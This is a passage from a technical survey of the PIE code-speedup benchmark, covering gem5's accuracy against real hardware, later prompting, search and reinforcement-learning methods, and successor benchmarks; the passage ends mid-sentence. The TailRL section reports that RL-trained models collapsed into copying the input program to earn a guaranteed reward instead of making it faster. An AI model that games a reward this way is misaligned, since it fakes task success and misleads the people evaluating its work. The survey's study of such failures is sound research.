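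For AEGIS, their method based on small edits, Anupam and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the separate changes in each high-quality pair and apply them to the slow program one at a time, producing a series of intermediate programs. They don't count the changes by kind, and they warn that a single step may not bring a large speedup. Running every intermediate program in gem5 would show how much time each step saved, provided that the steps were correct and together reproduced the human edit. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown for PIE's human edits.

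## How far simulated speedups hold on real processors

Shypula and colleagues chose gem5 because it gives the same time for a program on every run. Ideally, that time would also match a real chip's, but for PIE an accurate speedup, meaning the ratio of two programs' times, matters more. Repeatability doesn't guarantee that either the times or their ratio is accurate.

Wrong times don't always produce a wrong speedup. If gem5 makes both programs look 30% slower than they are, the errors cancel. In general,

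simulated speedup = real speedup × (error factor of the slow program / error factor of the fast program),

where a program's error factor is its simulated time divided by its real time. Suppose an edit replaces arithmetic with table lookups and makes a program 1.5 times as fast on a real chip. If gem5 underestimates the time of the arithmetic version by 20% and overestimates that of the lookup version by 20%, the simulated speedup is 1.5 × 0.8/1.2, or 1.0×, and the edit looks useless.

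Shypula and colleagues' paper doesn't compare gem5 speedups with hardware speedups for the same programs, and neither does later work with PIE's simulator. The correlation of 0.89 that Anupam and colleagues report is between gem5 times on five tests and gem5 times on the full set of tests, so it doesn't measure agreement with hardware. The evidence on real processors is therefore indirect, and comes from the settings of the simulated chip, studies of gem5's accuracy on other programs, and one group that timed PIE programs on a server.

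### The simulated Skylake chip

PIE's Skylake settings come from the UC Davis Computer Architecture Research Group, which published them as *gem5 skylake config*, a project for comparing gem5 with real hardware. PIE's Verbatim setting is probably the project's UnCalibCPU version, which follows the chip's documentation. A second version, CalibCPU, departs from the documentation in places to compensate for features that gem5 lacks. A third, MaxCPU, has an unrealistically wide and fast pipeline.

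The choice of version matters because gem5 lacks two features of the real chip. An Intel processor translates each instruction into one or more simpler steps, called micro-ops. Skylake stores recently translated micro-ops in a small cache, so it doesn't have to translate a loop again on every pass. It also fuses some neighbouring operations, such as a comparison and the jump that depends on it, so they take up one place in the pipeline.

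The settings imitate the micro-op cache by giving the simulated instruction cache a delay of one cycle instead of the real chip's four. CalibCPU makes up for the missing fusion by widening the pipeline from four micro-ops per cycle to seven. UnCalibCPU keeps the documented width of four, but without fusion each slot does less work than on the real chip.

The lack of micro-op fusion in gem5 could distort a speedup. For example, one pass of a slow loop might have eight micro-ops, four of which the real chip fuses into two pairs. At four per cycle, the resulting six take 1.5 cycles on the chip, while the original eight take two in gem5. One pass of the faster loop has four micro-ops, none of which can fuse, and takes one cycle on both. If pipeline width is the only limit, the real speedup is 1.5× and the simulated one 2.0×. Widening the simulated pipeline to seven is only a rough remedy, since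 it also speeds up code that has nothing to fuse.

The memory settings are approximate too. The simulated first-level data cache has a delay of one cycle, compared with four on the real chip, which could make table lookups appear slightly faster than they are. The UC Davis group lists no hardware values for several other parts of the memory system, including the prefetchers, which load data before the program requests it.

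### How accurate gem5 is on other programs

Akram and Sawalha, in *Validation of the gem5 Simulator for x86 Architectures* (2019), compared gem5 with an Intel Core i7-4770, a chip from the Haswell generation, which came before Skylake. They used 21 microbenchmarks, tiny programs that each repeat one kind of work in a loop. For each one, they compared instructions per cycle in gem5 and on the real chip, before and after correcting the simulator.

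| Kind of work | Microbenchmarks | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 4 | 39% | 9% |
| Chains of dependent instructions | 6 | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 458% | 0.5% |
| Memory | 6 | 38.7% | 7.7% |

The average error across the four kinds of work fell from 136% to just under 6%. The 136% figure overstates the problem for PIE, because about 100 percentage points of it come from a single microbenchmark. gem5 had treated floating-point multiplication and division as additions, and in one case it ran 21.3 times as many instructions per cycle as the real chip. Few contest programs spend most of their time on floating-point division.

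Another error is more relevant to contest programs, which often loop over the same array many times. One microbenchmark repeatedly read an array that exactly filled the 32 KB first-level cache. At the end of each pass, gem5 wrongly predicted that the loop would continue and fetched data from beyond the array, which pushed useful data out of the cache. This caused 120 cache misses per 1,000 instructions, compared with about 0.1 on the real chip. Akram and Sawalha fixed the error by adding a predictor that recognises when loops end. Shypula and colleagues don't say whether their copy of gem5 includes this fix or any of the others.

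Even the corrected simulator's 6% figure applies only to microbenchmarks. Pathak, Klein and colleagues (2025) collected earlier validation studies and added their own in *Towards Accurate RISC-V Full System Simulation via Component-Level Calibration*. In several of these studies, researchers tuned a simulator on small tests and then tried it on SPEC, a standard suite of large, realistic programs.

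| Simulator and real processor | Mean error on the tuning tests | Mean error on SPEC |
|---|---|---|
| SimAlpha, Alpha workstation | 2% | 18% |
| SiNUCA, two Intel processors | 6–10% | 19% |
| gem5, Intel Haswell (Akram and Sawalha) | 6% | not tested |
| gem5, two RISC-V processors (Pathak and colleagues) | 14–16% | 19–23% |

SiNUCA's error was roughly two or three times as high on SPEC as on the microbenchmarks. Akram and Sawalha used the same microbenchmarks, so this result is probably the best guide to how accurate their simulator would be on larger programs.

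Pathak and colleagues attribute such increases to overfitting. A detailed simulator has many adjustable delays and sizes, and wrong values can combine to give the right total on a small test. The errors stop cancelling when a program does a different mix of work. To reduce the problem, the team tuned gem5 on ten programs from stress-ng, a tool that puts heavy load on parts of a computer. They chose the ten to represent a much larger set. The error still rose on SPEC, but by less. Their processors are also much simpler than Skylake.

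PIE programs differ from both kinds of test because they run briefly, start with empty caches, and spend much of their time turning text into numbers and calling library functions. Some simulation details that hardly affect SPEC could matter a lot for them. *Benchmarking for Single Feature Attribution with Microarchitecture Cliffs* (2026) warns generally that designers may simplify a feature in a simulator and later find that it strongly affects performance in specific cases.

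If gem5's errors on PIE programs average about 20%, as they do on SPEC, and are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 25%. For two unrelated programs, the error in the ratio of their times would have a standard deviation of about 35%. Two versions of one program usually have much in common, so their errors should be similar. If the correlation between those errors is 0.9, the standard deviation of the ratio's error falls to about 11%. An error of that size hardly matters for a speedup of 5×, but it is as large as PIE's 10% threshold. The real error could be larger, because nobody appears to have published SPEC errors for PIE's Skylake settings.

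Best@8 selects the version with the highest simulated speedup, so it tends to favour versions whose speed gem5 overestimates. Training a model on gem5's times could introduce the same bias.

### Input, output and the operating system

Shypula and colleagues' documentation doesn't specify whether PIE simulates a whole operating system or only emulates system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The UC Davis project has scripts for both modes, so it isn't clear which one PIE uses.

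Emulation seems more likely, because booting Linux in a detailed simulation would take far longer than PIE's two-minute limit. The team could have started every test from a saved copy of an already booted machine, but they don't describe doing so.

Emulation leaves out most of the operating system's own time, which affects some input and output edits more than others. Replacing `cin` with `scanf` mainly saves work inside the C++ library, which gem5 simulates in either mode, while replacing `endl` with an ordinary line break mainly saves system calls. Suppose a program prints 100,000 lines with `endl`, spending 10 milliseconds in its own code and 50 milliseconds in system calls, at half a microsecond per call. If an edit cuts the program's own time to 5 milliseconds and removes nearly all the calls, the real speedup is about 60/5, or 12×, but emulation would show only 10/5, or 2×.

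Emulation could also understate the speedup from making an array smaller. Linux usually provides memory in 4 KiB pages, each when the program first uses it. An array of two million four-byte integers needs about 2,000 pages. If each page took half a microsecond to provide, the array would add about a millisecond of run time that emulation mostly leaves out.

The time Linux takes to start a program has the opposite effect. It is about the same for the slow version and the fast one, so including it pulls the speedup towards 1. If a program's own work falls from 0.2 milliseconds to 0.1 and starting it takes 1 millisecond, the total falls from 1.2 milliseconds to 1.1. The speedup is 2.0× without the start-up time but only 1.09× with it, which is too small to count as an improvement in PIE. Many of PIE's tests may be about this short, because the two-minute limit allows only 1.2 milliseconds of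 simulated time at Bruce's estimate of gem5's speed.

Start-up time matters when someone runs a program once on a small input, but it matters much less on the large inputs for which people usually want a faster program.

### Which edits should carry over

Edits that remove most of a program's operations should make it faster on almost any processor. The remainder search described earlier went from a million combinations to 100 when B was 100. Even if gem5 were wrong by a factor of two about the time per step in one version, the new search would still be thousands of times faster. The speedup of the whole program is less certain, because once the search takes almost no time, the program spends most of its running time starting up, reading and printing. A gem5 simulation can correctly show a large speedup but get its size badly wrong, for example by giving 60× when the speedup on a real processor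 is 20×. Such an error fully affects PIE's mean speedup but doesn't change percent optimized.

Speedups from edits that depend on the cache carry over less reliably to real processors. The simulated chip has a 1 MiB second-level cache, like the server versions of Skylake, while the desktop versions have 256 KiB. An array of 200,000 four-byte integers fits in the larger cache but not the smaller one, so shrinking a larger array to this size could help more on the simulated chip than on a desktop Skylake. Replacing a tree-based `map` with a hash map changes where data sits in memory, so the gain depends on cache sizes and prefetching as well as the number of comparisons.

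Faster input and output should help on real machines too, but the gain depends on the operating system and on how much of the running time is start-up. The 10.06× speedup that Anupam and colleagues give as an example probably came mostly from replacing `cin` and `cout`, so it would be a good case to time on hardware.

### PIE programs timed on a real server

In *Search-Based LLMs for Code Optimization* (2024), Gao, Gao and colleagues timed PIE's programs on a real machine. Their method, SBLLM, has a model write several faster versions of a program and runs them on a few tests. It then gives the model up to three of these versions, preferably correct and fast ones that differ from each other, along with two example edits from the training data, one similar to what the model has tried and one different. The model combines and extends these ideas in a new version, and the process repeats for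 up to four rounds.

The SBLLM team compiled the C++ programs with GCC 9.4.0 at -O3 and ran each one 25 times on a server with an Intel Xeon Platinum 8276 processor. They discarded the first run and averaged the rest. With GPT-4 and five answers per program, SBLLM achieved a mean speedup of 1.55×.

SBLLM's 1.55× speedup was measured on a server, while the 3.93× that PIE's dynamic retrieval reached with GPT-4 was measured in gem5. Anupam and colleagues compare the two figures and conclude that PIE's method does substantially better. Gao and colleagues also tried GPT-4 with retrieved examples and measured a 1.45× speedup on their server, slightly less than SBLLM's. Their retrieval matched the text of programs, while PIE's used a model to judge similarity, so this doesn't exactly repeat PIE's method, but it is a fairer comparison than one between server and gem5 measurements.

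Kim and colleagues reran SBLLM with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and took the times from gem5. The table compares the three groups' results. "Several answers" means eight for Shypula and colleagues and five for the other two groups.

| Group and timing | Model and method | Optimized, one answer | Speedup, one answer | Optimized, several answers | Speedup, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
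| Shypula and colleagues, gem5 | GPT-3.5, instruction only | 16.3% | 1.20× | 39.2% | 1.54× |
| Gao and colleagues, server | GPT-3.5, instruction only | 0.9% | 1.01× | 4.8% | 1.08× |
| Shypula and colleagues, gem5 | GPT-4, retrieval | 51.0% | 2.53× | 76.1% | 3.93× |
| Gao and colleagues, server | GPT-4, retrieval | 6.7% | 1.33× | 14.4% | 1.45× |
| Gao and colleagues, server | GPT-3.5, SBLLM | 5.9% | 1.21× | 8.2% | 1.22× |
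| Gao and colleagues, server | GPT-4, SBLLM | 5.5% | 1.43× | 16.5% | 1.55× |
| Kim and colleagues, gem5 | Qwen 7B, instruction only | 5.9% | 1.17× | 15.9% | 1.44× |
| Kim and colleagues, gem5 | Qwen 7B, SBLLM | 2.4% | 1.06× | 7.6% | 1.22× |

The most closely matched comparison between gem5 and real hardware uses GPT-3.5 prompted with only an instruction. Shypula et al. and Gao et al. both used gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 at the same temperature and with nearly the same compiler. With one answer per program, the model improved 16.3% of programs in Shypula et al.'s gem5 tests but only 0.9% on Gao et al.'s server. The number of answers can't explain this gap, since even five answers per program improved only 4.8% on the server.

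The processor type probably isn't the main reason either, because the Xeon Platinum 8276 is a Cascade Lake chip, with cores very similar to those of server Skylake chips. Start-up time is a more plausible explanation. Gao and colleagues don't mention subtracting it, and as the example above shows, including it can make even a doubling in speed fall below the 10% threshold. If start-up time is the main reason, much of the gap comes from what each group included in the running time, and gem5's timings of the programs' own work could still be fairly accurate.

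Other differences may have contributed. Gao and colleagues worded their prompts differently, and for the instruction-only method they used the most probable of five generated answers as the single answer. They also built their own test inputs from CodeNet's examples and AlphaCode's tests, with an average of 95.9 per problem for the final evaluation. They don't mention removing tests that would be slow in gem5. If they kept more large inputs, better algorithms should have produced larger speedups on the server than in gem5, which would make the low scores harder to explain.

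The test programs differed as well. Gao and colleagues list 994 C++ test programs, while PIE has 978, but their GPT-3.5 percentages correspond to a total of about 877 programs. Nearly half of PIE's test set comes from a single problem, so losing programs from that problem could change the scores noticeably.

The SBLLM paper tested GPT-4 on only a random 10% of the programs to save money. Its percentages correspond to 91 programs, of which 15 were at least 10% faster, so the 1.55× average speedup depends on very few programs. A single 25-fold speedup would account for about half of the total gain.

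Kim and colleagues' rerun changed even more. They used a smaller model, compressed its weights to 4 bits each, and took examples only from the 4,085 high-quality pairs. They tested on their balanced set of 255 programs, with at most ten tests each. They say their 1.22× speedup is unsurprising because SBLLM also achieved only 1.22× with GPT-3.5 in the original paper. But the model, programs, tests and timing all differed, so the match could easily be a coincidence and isn't evidence that gem5 agrees with hardware.

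On the server, SBLLM had a higher five-answer speedup than plain instructions with all four models that Gao and colleagues tried, but in Kim and colleagues' rerun it had a lower one, 1.22× against 1.44×. Kim and colleagues attribute this to repeated rewriting, which tends to break programs. With five answers, SBLLM produced a correct version of 55.8% of the programs, compared with 68.1% for plain instructions. The reversal may therefore have little to do with gem5.

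A direct test would time the same programs on the same inputs in gem5 and on a Skylake server, measuring start-up time separately. It could use the outputs of Shypula and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which are already published. Noise on the server would make speedups near 1.1× hard to check, but it would hardly affect measurements of the large speedups that contribute most to PIE's averages.

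## Later methods on the same dataset, 2024 to 2026

Most later groups kept PIE's slow-fast pairs and its simulator but changed how models use the pairs. In 2023, the best results came from fine-tuning. The highest published scores now come from prompting and search. These methods draw examples from the pairs and use gem5's times to choose which of many candidate programs to keep. In late 2025 and 2026, some groups also began using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts.

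### Patches instead of whole programs

A model trained on PIE outputs the entire program, even if only one line needs to change. In *Supersonic* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Chen, Fang and Monperrus used a model that writes a patch instead, a list of lines to remove and add. The system first strips the comments from the slow program and standardizes its layout. The model then predicts the patch, and a final step checks it and applies it to the program. In the paper's own tests, patches worked much better than whole programs.

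Kim and colleagues tested the released *Supersonic* model on their balanced set of 255 PIE programs. With five answers per program, it produced a correct version of only 14.75% of them, and the average speedup was 1.01×. More than 80% of its patches were malformed. The slow input and output calls were removed in 80% of the outputs where they should have been, but an output could pass that check by just deleting the code. *Supersonic* builds on CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, so its poor results are weak evidence about how well a current model would write patches.

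### Searching with retrieved examples

Dynamic retrieval, the best prompting method in the original PIE paper, picks training programs whose code resembles the slow program and puts several pairs in one prompt. Anupam and colleagues, who include Shypula, changed both how the examples are chosen and what happens afterwards. Their method, Retrieval Augmented Search (RAS), works in rounds:

1. A language model describes the slow program's algorithm in one sentence.
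2. A second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and a search finds the eight training pairs whose slow programs have the most similar descriptions.
3. The language model writes eight new versions of the program, each with a different one of the eight pairs in the prompt.
4. gem5 times the new versions, and RAS keeps the fastest one that passes the tests. If none passes, it keeps the program it started with.
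5. The next round starts from the program that RAS kept.

RAS generates 32 candidates per program over four rounds. It describes the program again in each round, so if the first round changed the algorithm, RAS can find examples that suit the new one in the second. Its library consists of 4,080 of PIE's high-quality pairs, and it doesn't reuse a pair that has already led to a winning version.

The table gives average speedups on 973 of PIE's test programs. Every method had 32 candidates per program, and the programmers' own faster versions averaged 3.63×.

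| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.31× | 1.73× | 2.89× |
| Dynamic retrieval | 4.43× | 4.23× | 7.03× |
| Search in rounds, examples chosen by code | 5.84× | 4.93× | 7.62× |
| RAS | 8.03× | 8.70× | 9.18× |
| AEGIS | 6.08× | 5.37× | 6.48× |

With Qwen3-Coder, RAS doubled the speedup of dynamic retrieval. With DeepSeek 3.2, the strongest of the three models, the advantage shrank to about 30%.

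Anupam and colleagues consider the search and the descriptions roughly equally important, but the descriptions made a larger difference in their results. With Qwen3-Coder, searching in rounds raised the speedup only from 4.23× to 4.93×, and choosing examples by description then raised it to 8.70×. Some of the second gain may come from more varied prompts, though, because RAS uses eight prompts with one example each, while the version that compares code takes eight answers from a single prompt with four examples.

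With DeepSeek 3.2, one round of RAS (eight candidates) gave 8.03×, compared with 7.03× for 32 candidates from dynamic retrieval. This is probably because contest programmers use the same variable names and idioms in unrelated programs, so a search that compares code finds misleading matches. An embedding model built for code narrowed the gap only a little.

Keeping the fastest of 32 programs could favour incorrect ones, which are often fast because they skip work. To measure this, Anupam and colleagues ignored correctness when selecting among GPT-4o's programs. RAS then chose an incorrect program for only five of the 973. This count relies on the tests, so it would miss bugs they don't catch, such as an array that is slightly too small. They also ran ten programs through a model checker, a tool that looks for any input, within set bounds, on which two programs differ. It found eight equivalent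 to the originals, and the other two had only minor differences such as extra line breaks. The ten are a favourable sample because they had to be simple enough for the tool to handle.

### Smaller edits for smaller gains

RAS tends to rewrite much of the program in the first round, which makes it hard for a person to see which change helped. To address this, the variant AEGIS replaces the training pairs with the small steps described earlier, which GPT-4o produced by splitting each human edit into separate changes. GPT-4o also rewrites each step's description in general terms so that it can apply to other programs. The search then retrieves a step, its description and an example, and prompts the model to make that one kind of change.

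With GPT-4o, the average edit shrank by 17%, from 258 characters to 213, and the speedup fell by 24%, from 8.03× to 6.08×. The tradeoff was worse with Qwen3-Coder, where edits shrank by 25% and the speedup fell by 38%. With DeepSeek 3.2, AEGIS did worse than dynamic retrieval.

In one published case, RAS made a program 7.34 times faster, while AEGIS made it 2.35 times faster. Anupam and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise because a single step often brings little speedup, and because several retrieved steps may come from the same original pair, which gives the model less variety. AEGIS was still improving in the later rounds, so more rounds might narrow the gap.

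The number of changed characters is also a rough measure of how easy an edit is to follow. Renaming a variable throughout a program can change hundreds of characters and still be easy to follow, while changing one loop limit can take careful thought to check.

### Written advice in place of bare examples

ECO, the 2025 method from Kim and colleagues, adds written advice to the slow-fast pairs, which don't include an explanation of why the fast program is faster. The advice is taken from descriptions of inefficiencies that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced for the 4,085 high-quality pairs. To speed up a new program, ECO has the model describe the program's bottlenecks, then finds the two most similar pieces of advice and puts them in the prompt with their pairs.

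ECO also checks the program against fixed rules. A tool called Joern turns the code into a graph of its parts and their dependencies, and each rule searches the graph for one kind of inefficiency. One rule looks for a function that calls itself but doesn't store its results in a table. If a rule matches, ECO adds a sentence to the prompt, naming the lines and suggesting a fix.

These are the results on the balanced set, with five answers per program:

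| Model | Speedup, instruction only | Speedup, ECO | Correct, instruction only | Correct, ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 1.30× | 1.85× | 55.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.44× | 3.26× | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1.48× | 3.67× | 67.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.53× | 3.97× | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| o4-mini | 1.99× | 7.81× | 95.3% | 97.3% |

OpenAI's o4-mini gained by far the most. The smallest model broke more programs with the advice than without it, presumably because it attempted changes it couldn't carry out.

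The choice of advice mattered as much as having any. When Kim and colleagues picked pairs by code similarity and attached the matching advice, the results were slightly worse than with the pairs alone. This fits the evidence from RAS that code similarity is a poor way to choose helpful examples. However, RAS matches programs using descriptions of their algorithms, while ECO uses descriptions of what makes them slow. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same programs.

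Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the same 4,085 pairs. With five answers, the fine-tuned model reached 3.73×, compared with 3.26× for the original model with ECO. With one answer, the figures were 2.23× and 2.15×, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. ECO's prompts therefore produced most of the speedup that fine-tuning on eight graphics processors had achieved. ECO's 7.81× comes from a much stronger model, so it isn't evidence that prompting beats fine-tuning. However, prompting does work with models whose weights only their developers can train.

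The advice also helped outside PIE. On 300 programs from Codeforces, a contest site that isn't part of CodeNet, it raised o4-mini's speedup from 1.41× to 4.55×.

### Training a small model to plan

Yang and colleagues returned to fine-tuning in December 2025, but had the model write a plan before the code. Each training example contains the slow program, a list of named strategies with reasons, and the fast program. They chose 5,000 of their reworked PIE pairs so that common strategies such as loop unrolling would not dominate. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder trained this way reached a 2.50× speedup in a single attempt. Without the written strategies it reached 2.11×, and the same model trained on PIE's original high-quality pairs reached 1.98×.

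They then had a planner with 1.5 billion parameters write only the strategies, and a larger model with fixed weights write the program. They trained the planner further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has a model answer the same question several times and makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A plan scored −100 if the resulting program didn't compile and −1 if the program was slower than the original. Otherwise the plan's score was the speedup squared, so a tenfold speedup scored 100 and a twofold speedup scored 4.

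This training raised the speedup of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2.54× to 3.03×. With the trained planner, GPT-5 reached 4.82× in one attempt, up from 1.96× on its own, and 98% of its programs were correct. The results table has no score for GPT-5 with the planner before GRPO, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from GRPO rather than from having a plan at all. The gain with Qwen2.5 suggests that GRPO's share was modest.

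Researchers also continued to use search without further training the model. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each attempt, the model was given the test results and running time, and generated a critique before the next attempt. On 68 PIE programs, with a budget of 64 candidates each, the median speedup was 1.74×, compared with 1.42× for the same search without critiques and 1.32× for 64 independent attempts.

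### Learning from gem5's times alone

The trained models described so far all learned from the human programmers' faster versions. In September 2026, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on only PIE's slow programs (*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*). The model's reward for each rewrite was the rewrite's speedup in gem5, or zero if it failed any test.

Learning from an existing program is easier than writing a fast one from scratch, as Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, point out. But it also offers a shortcut, because a model that copies its input always earns exactly 1. Before training, 74.4% of Qwen3's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. If the faster ones had averaged 5×, the average reward for an attempt would have been

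0.235 × 1 + 0.021 × 5 = 0.34,

far less than the reward for copying. Two standard methods that maximize average reward, GRPO and RLOO, both ended up copying. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and practically none were faster.

The new method, TailRL, gives more weight to rare successes. For every possible speedup threshold, it divides a fixed amount of credit among the attempts that exceeded it. If 16 attempts at one program include 11 wrong answers, four copies of the original and one program that is ten times faster, the average reward is 14/16, or 0.875. A copy's reward of 1 is slightly above that average, so a standard method makes copies more likely. Under TailRL, the five correct attempts share the credit for thresholds between 0 and 1, and get 0.2 each. The fast program also gets all 9 units of credit for thresholds from 1 to 10, for a total of 9.2. The average credit is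 0.625, so a copy, with 0.2, is below average and becomes less likely.

With 1,024 attempts per program, the model trained with TailRL reached an average speedup of 7.7×, compared with 0.98× for GRPO and 0.96× for RLOO. The last two averages are below 1× because a failure counts as zero here, whereas PIE counts it as 1.0×. TailRL was still improving when training stopped after one pass through the data. Yang and colleagues had used GRPO without such a collapse, but their planner wrote only advice, so it couldn't copy the program.

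### Why the scores can't be ranked

The highest published average on PIE appears to be 9.18×, from RAS with DeepSeek 3.2. The newest OpenAI model with a published score seems to be GPT-5, from 2025, so the results don't show what the best models of late 2026 could do. The table lists each group's best result but doesn't rank them.

| Group | Model and method | Test programs | Candidates per program | Speedup |
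|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shypula and colleagues | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 978 | 8 | 6.86× |
| Anupam and colleagues | DeepSeek 3.2, RAS | 973 | 32 | 9.18× |
| Kim and colleagues | o4-mini, ECO | 255 | 5 | 7.81× |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5, trained planner | 978 | 1 | 4.82× |
| Ou and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, critiques | 68 | 64 | 1.74× (median) |
| Ramasubramanian and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, TailRL | 878 | 1,024 | 7.7× |

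The difference in the number of candidates could alone reverse the ranking. GPT-5's 4.82× comes from a single attempt, and its result with 32 is unknown. Nearly half of the programs in the full test set solve the same problem, so a retrieval method that finds one good example for that problem can benefit on almost 500 programs. Kim and colleagues' balanced set limits this advantage to ten programs.

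Ou and colleagues report a median because a few very large speedups can distort the mean. They also chose their programs to cover as many problems as possible. The method behind their 1.74× could therefore score several times higher on the usual measure.

The number of tests also differs. Anupam and colleagues timed each program on five tests, Kim and colleagues used up to ten, and Yang and colleagues used 20, while the original test set has a median of 104. All of PIE's human edits passed the 10% threshold when Shypula and colleagues built the dataset, but 11 of the 973 fell below it on Anupam and colleagues' five tests.

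Ramasubramanian and colleagues removed unreliable tests and those on which the slow program ran for more than 14 billion gem5 ticks, or about 14 milliseconds at the usual one picosecond per tick. In training, they timed all versions of a program on its largest remaining test because this favours better algorithms.

Scores for the same baseline can differ widely between papers. CodeLlama 7B, trained on the high-quality pairs, reached a 1.40× speedup with 76% of its programs correct when Shypula and colleagues tested it, but 1.73× with 41% correct when Yang and colleagues did. Fewer tests should make more programs count as correct, so the number of tests can't explain the drop in correctness. Yang and colleagues very probably copied their GPT-4 row from the PIE paper, because its speedup, percent optimized and percent correct all match the 2023 results for chain-of-thought prompting after rounding.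 If so, the row reflects a different prompt and a different set of tests from the GPT-5 row below it.

Whether a method beats human programmers depends on which human baseline a paper uses. RAS far exceeds the 3.63× speedup that programmers achieved by revising their own programs. The fastest human solution to each problem gave a 9.56× speedup in the 2023 paper, slightly more than the best RAS score, although the two figures come from different sets of tests.

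### How much room is left

Methods that can try 32 candidates have almost no room left to improve on percent optimized. RAS with DeepSeek 3.2 made 99.1% of the programs at least 10% faster and failed on only nine. With GPT-4o it failed on 30, including six of the roughly ten programs in the test set that use Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. AEGIS had more trouble with binary search, where it failed on about 11 of 42 programs.

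Single attempts leave more room. GPT-5 alone sped up 53% of the programs by at least 10%, and 80% with the trained planner.

The average speedup has no fixed ceiling, since nobody knows the fastest possible version of each program, and a method could raise it a long way with edits that leave the algorithm unchanged. Ramasubramanian and colleagues show a program that their model sped up 27-fold. It counts the fewest single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. Both versions fill in the same table, cell by cell, but the faster one reads its input with `scanf` and no longer fills a four-megabyte table with zeros first. For two words of 1,000 letters, both versions would have to compute a million cells and the difference would be far smaller, so the words in the timed test must have been short. The edit is a real improvement on such inputs.

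### Solutions the models may have seen

CodeNet has been public since 2021, so newer models could have seen solutions to PIE's test problems during their original training. The clearest documented overlap is with *Supersonic*, whose released model was trained on CodeNet programs from AIZU and AtCoder, the two sites that supply PIE's problems. The model scored only 1.01×, so any advantage from this overlap was too small to matter.

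For the large commercial models, the evidence of prior exposure to CodeNet is indirect. Kim and colleagues built their Codeforces set to avoid overlap with CodeNet, and o4-mini's speedup with ECO was lower on that set (4.55×) than on PIE (7.81×). Prior exposure to CodeNet could contribute to this gap, but so could harder problems or advice that fits PIE better because it came from PIE. Codeforces solutions are also public, so o4-mini may have seen those too.

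GPT-5's 1.96× speedup with a plain instruction suggests that it doesn't just recall the fastest known solution when given a slow one. A retrieved example or a plan might still prompt it to use something it had seen in training. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these models can reproduce PIE's test solutions from memory.

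## What later benchmarks measure differently

Since PIE, most benchmarks of code speed have timed programs on real machines, so their developers have to deal with the timing noise that gem5 removes. These benchmarks also use different scores and test inputs, and some use code from real software instead of contest programs. Of the projects below, FasterPy and CppPerf point to a specific weakness in PIE, while most of the others don't present their differences as a response to it.

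### Scoring against other people's solutions

*Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model writes Python programs from problem descriptions. PIE measures speedup relative to the slow program it gives the model. Mercury has no starting program, so it compares the new program's running time with those of people's past solutions from LeetCode, a site for practising interview problems. The benchmark has 256 problems with an average of 18.4 solutions each, and Du's team times all of them on its own machine.

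The score, Beyond, places the new program between the slowest and the fastest of these solutions:

Beyond = (T_max − t) / (T_max − T_min),

where T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest times among the human solutions and t is the new program's time. A program slower than every human solution scores 0, and one faster than all of them scores 1. A wrong program also scores 0, whereas PIE would give it a speedup of 1.0×. Because no program can score above 1, a single enormous speedup can't dominate the average as it can in PIE.

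Beyond, which Du and colleagues describe as a percentile, depends on where a program's runtime falls between those of the fastest and slowest human solutions, rather than on how many solutions it beats. Suppose five human solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 milliseconds, and the model's program takes 200. Its score is (1,000 − 200)/900, or 89%, although it is faster than only one of the five. If the slowest solution had taken 300 milliseconds, the same program would score 50%. The score matches a true percentile only if the human times are evenly spread, an assumption that the team lists among its limitations.

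The team ran two models' programs with a quarter, half and all of a processor core, and the scores stayed about the same. This is expected if a slower machine multiplies every running time by the same factor, because the factor cancels out of the score formula, as it does in PIE's speedup. The test doesn't show what would happen on a processor with different caches, where some programs would slow down more than others.

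Du and colleagues also trained ten open models on other LeetCode problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the fastest solutions lowered Beyond for seven of the ten. Direct preference optimization, which here trained models to favour a fast solution over a slow one to the same problem, raised it for eight, including CodeLlama 34B, which rose from 42.4% to 63.9%. The preference data thus resembled PIE's pairs. The comparison isn't quite even, since preference training ran for 500 steps and fine-tuning for 200. Both methods used low-rank adapters, which had barely improved CodeLlama in PIE.

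Mercury is still in use. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) relies on it to measure the efficiency of a new model's code.

### Inputs that make slow code slow

Shypula and colleagues removed tests that took too long to simulate, whereas Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) sought long-running tests for EvalPerf, the benchmark they describe in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*. EvalPerf has 121 Python problems, chosen from 563 in two older collections that tested only correctness.

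For each problem, a language model wrote a small program that generates inputs of any requested size, because large enough inputs would not fit in the model's answer. A large input can still be quick to process. For example, a program that checks whether a number is prime can reject a huge even number after one division, but it has to try every possible divisor of a huge prime, so the generator has to look for large primes.

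Liu's team doubled the requested input size until some known correct solution needed more than 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory. PIE's two-minute limit allows about 0.28 seconds of simulated time at the fastest rate estimated earlier, so EvalPerf's tests can run at least 70 times longer. The slowest known solution still limits the input size, so one extremely slow solution can keep the inputs small for every other program.

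To score a new program, the team compares it with solutions that 21 open models had written, 50 per model. It sorts the correct ones from slow to fast and starts a new group wherever the cost drops sharply from one solution to the next. The drop has to exceed

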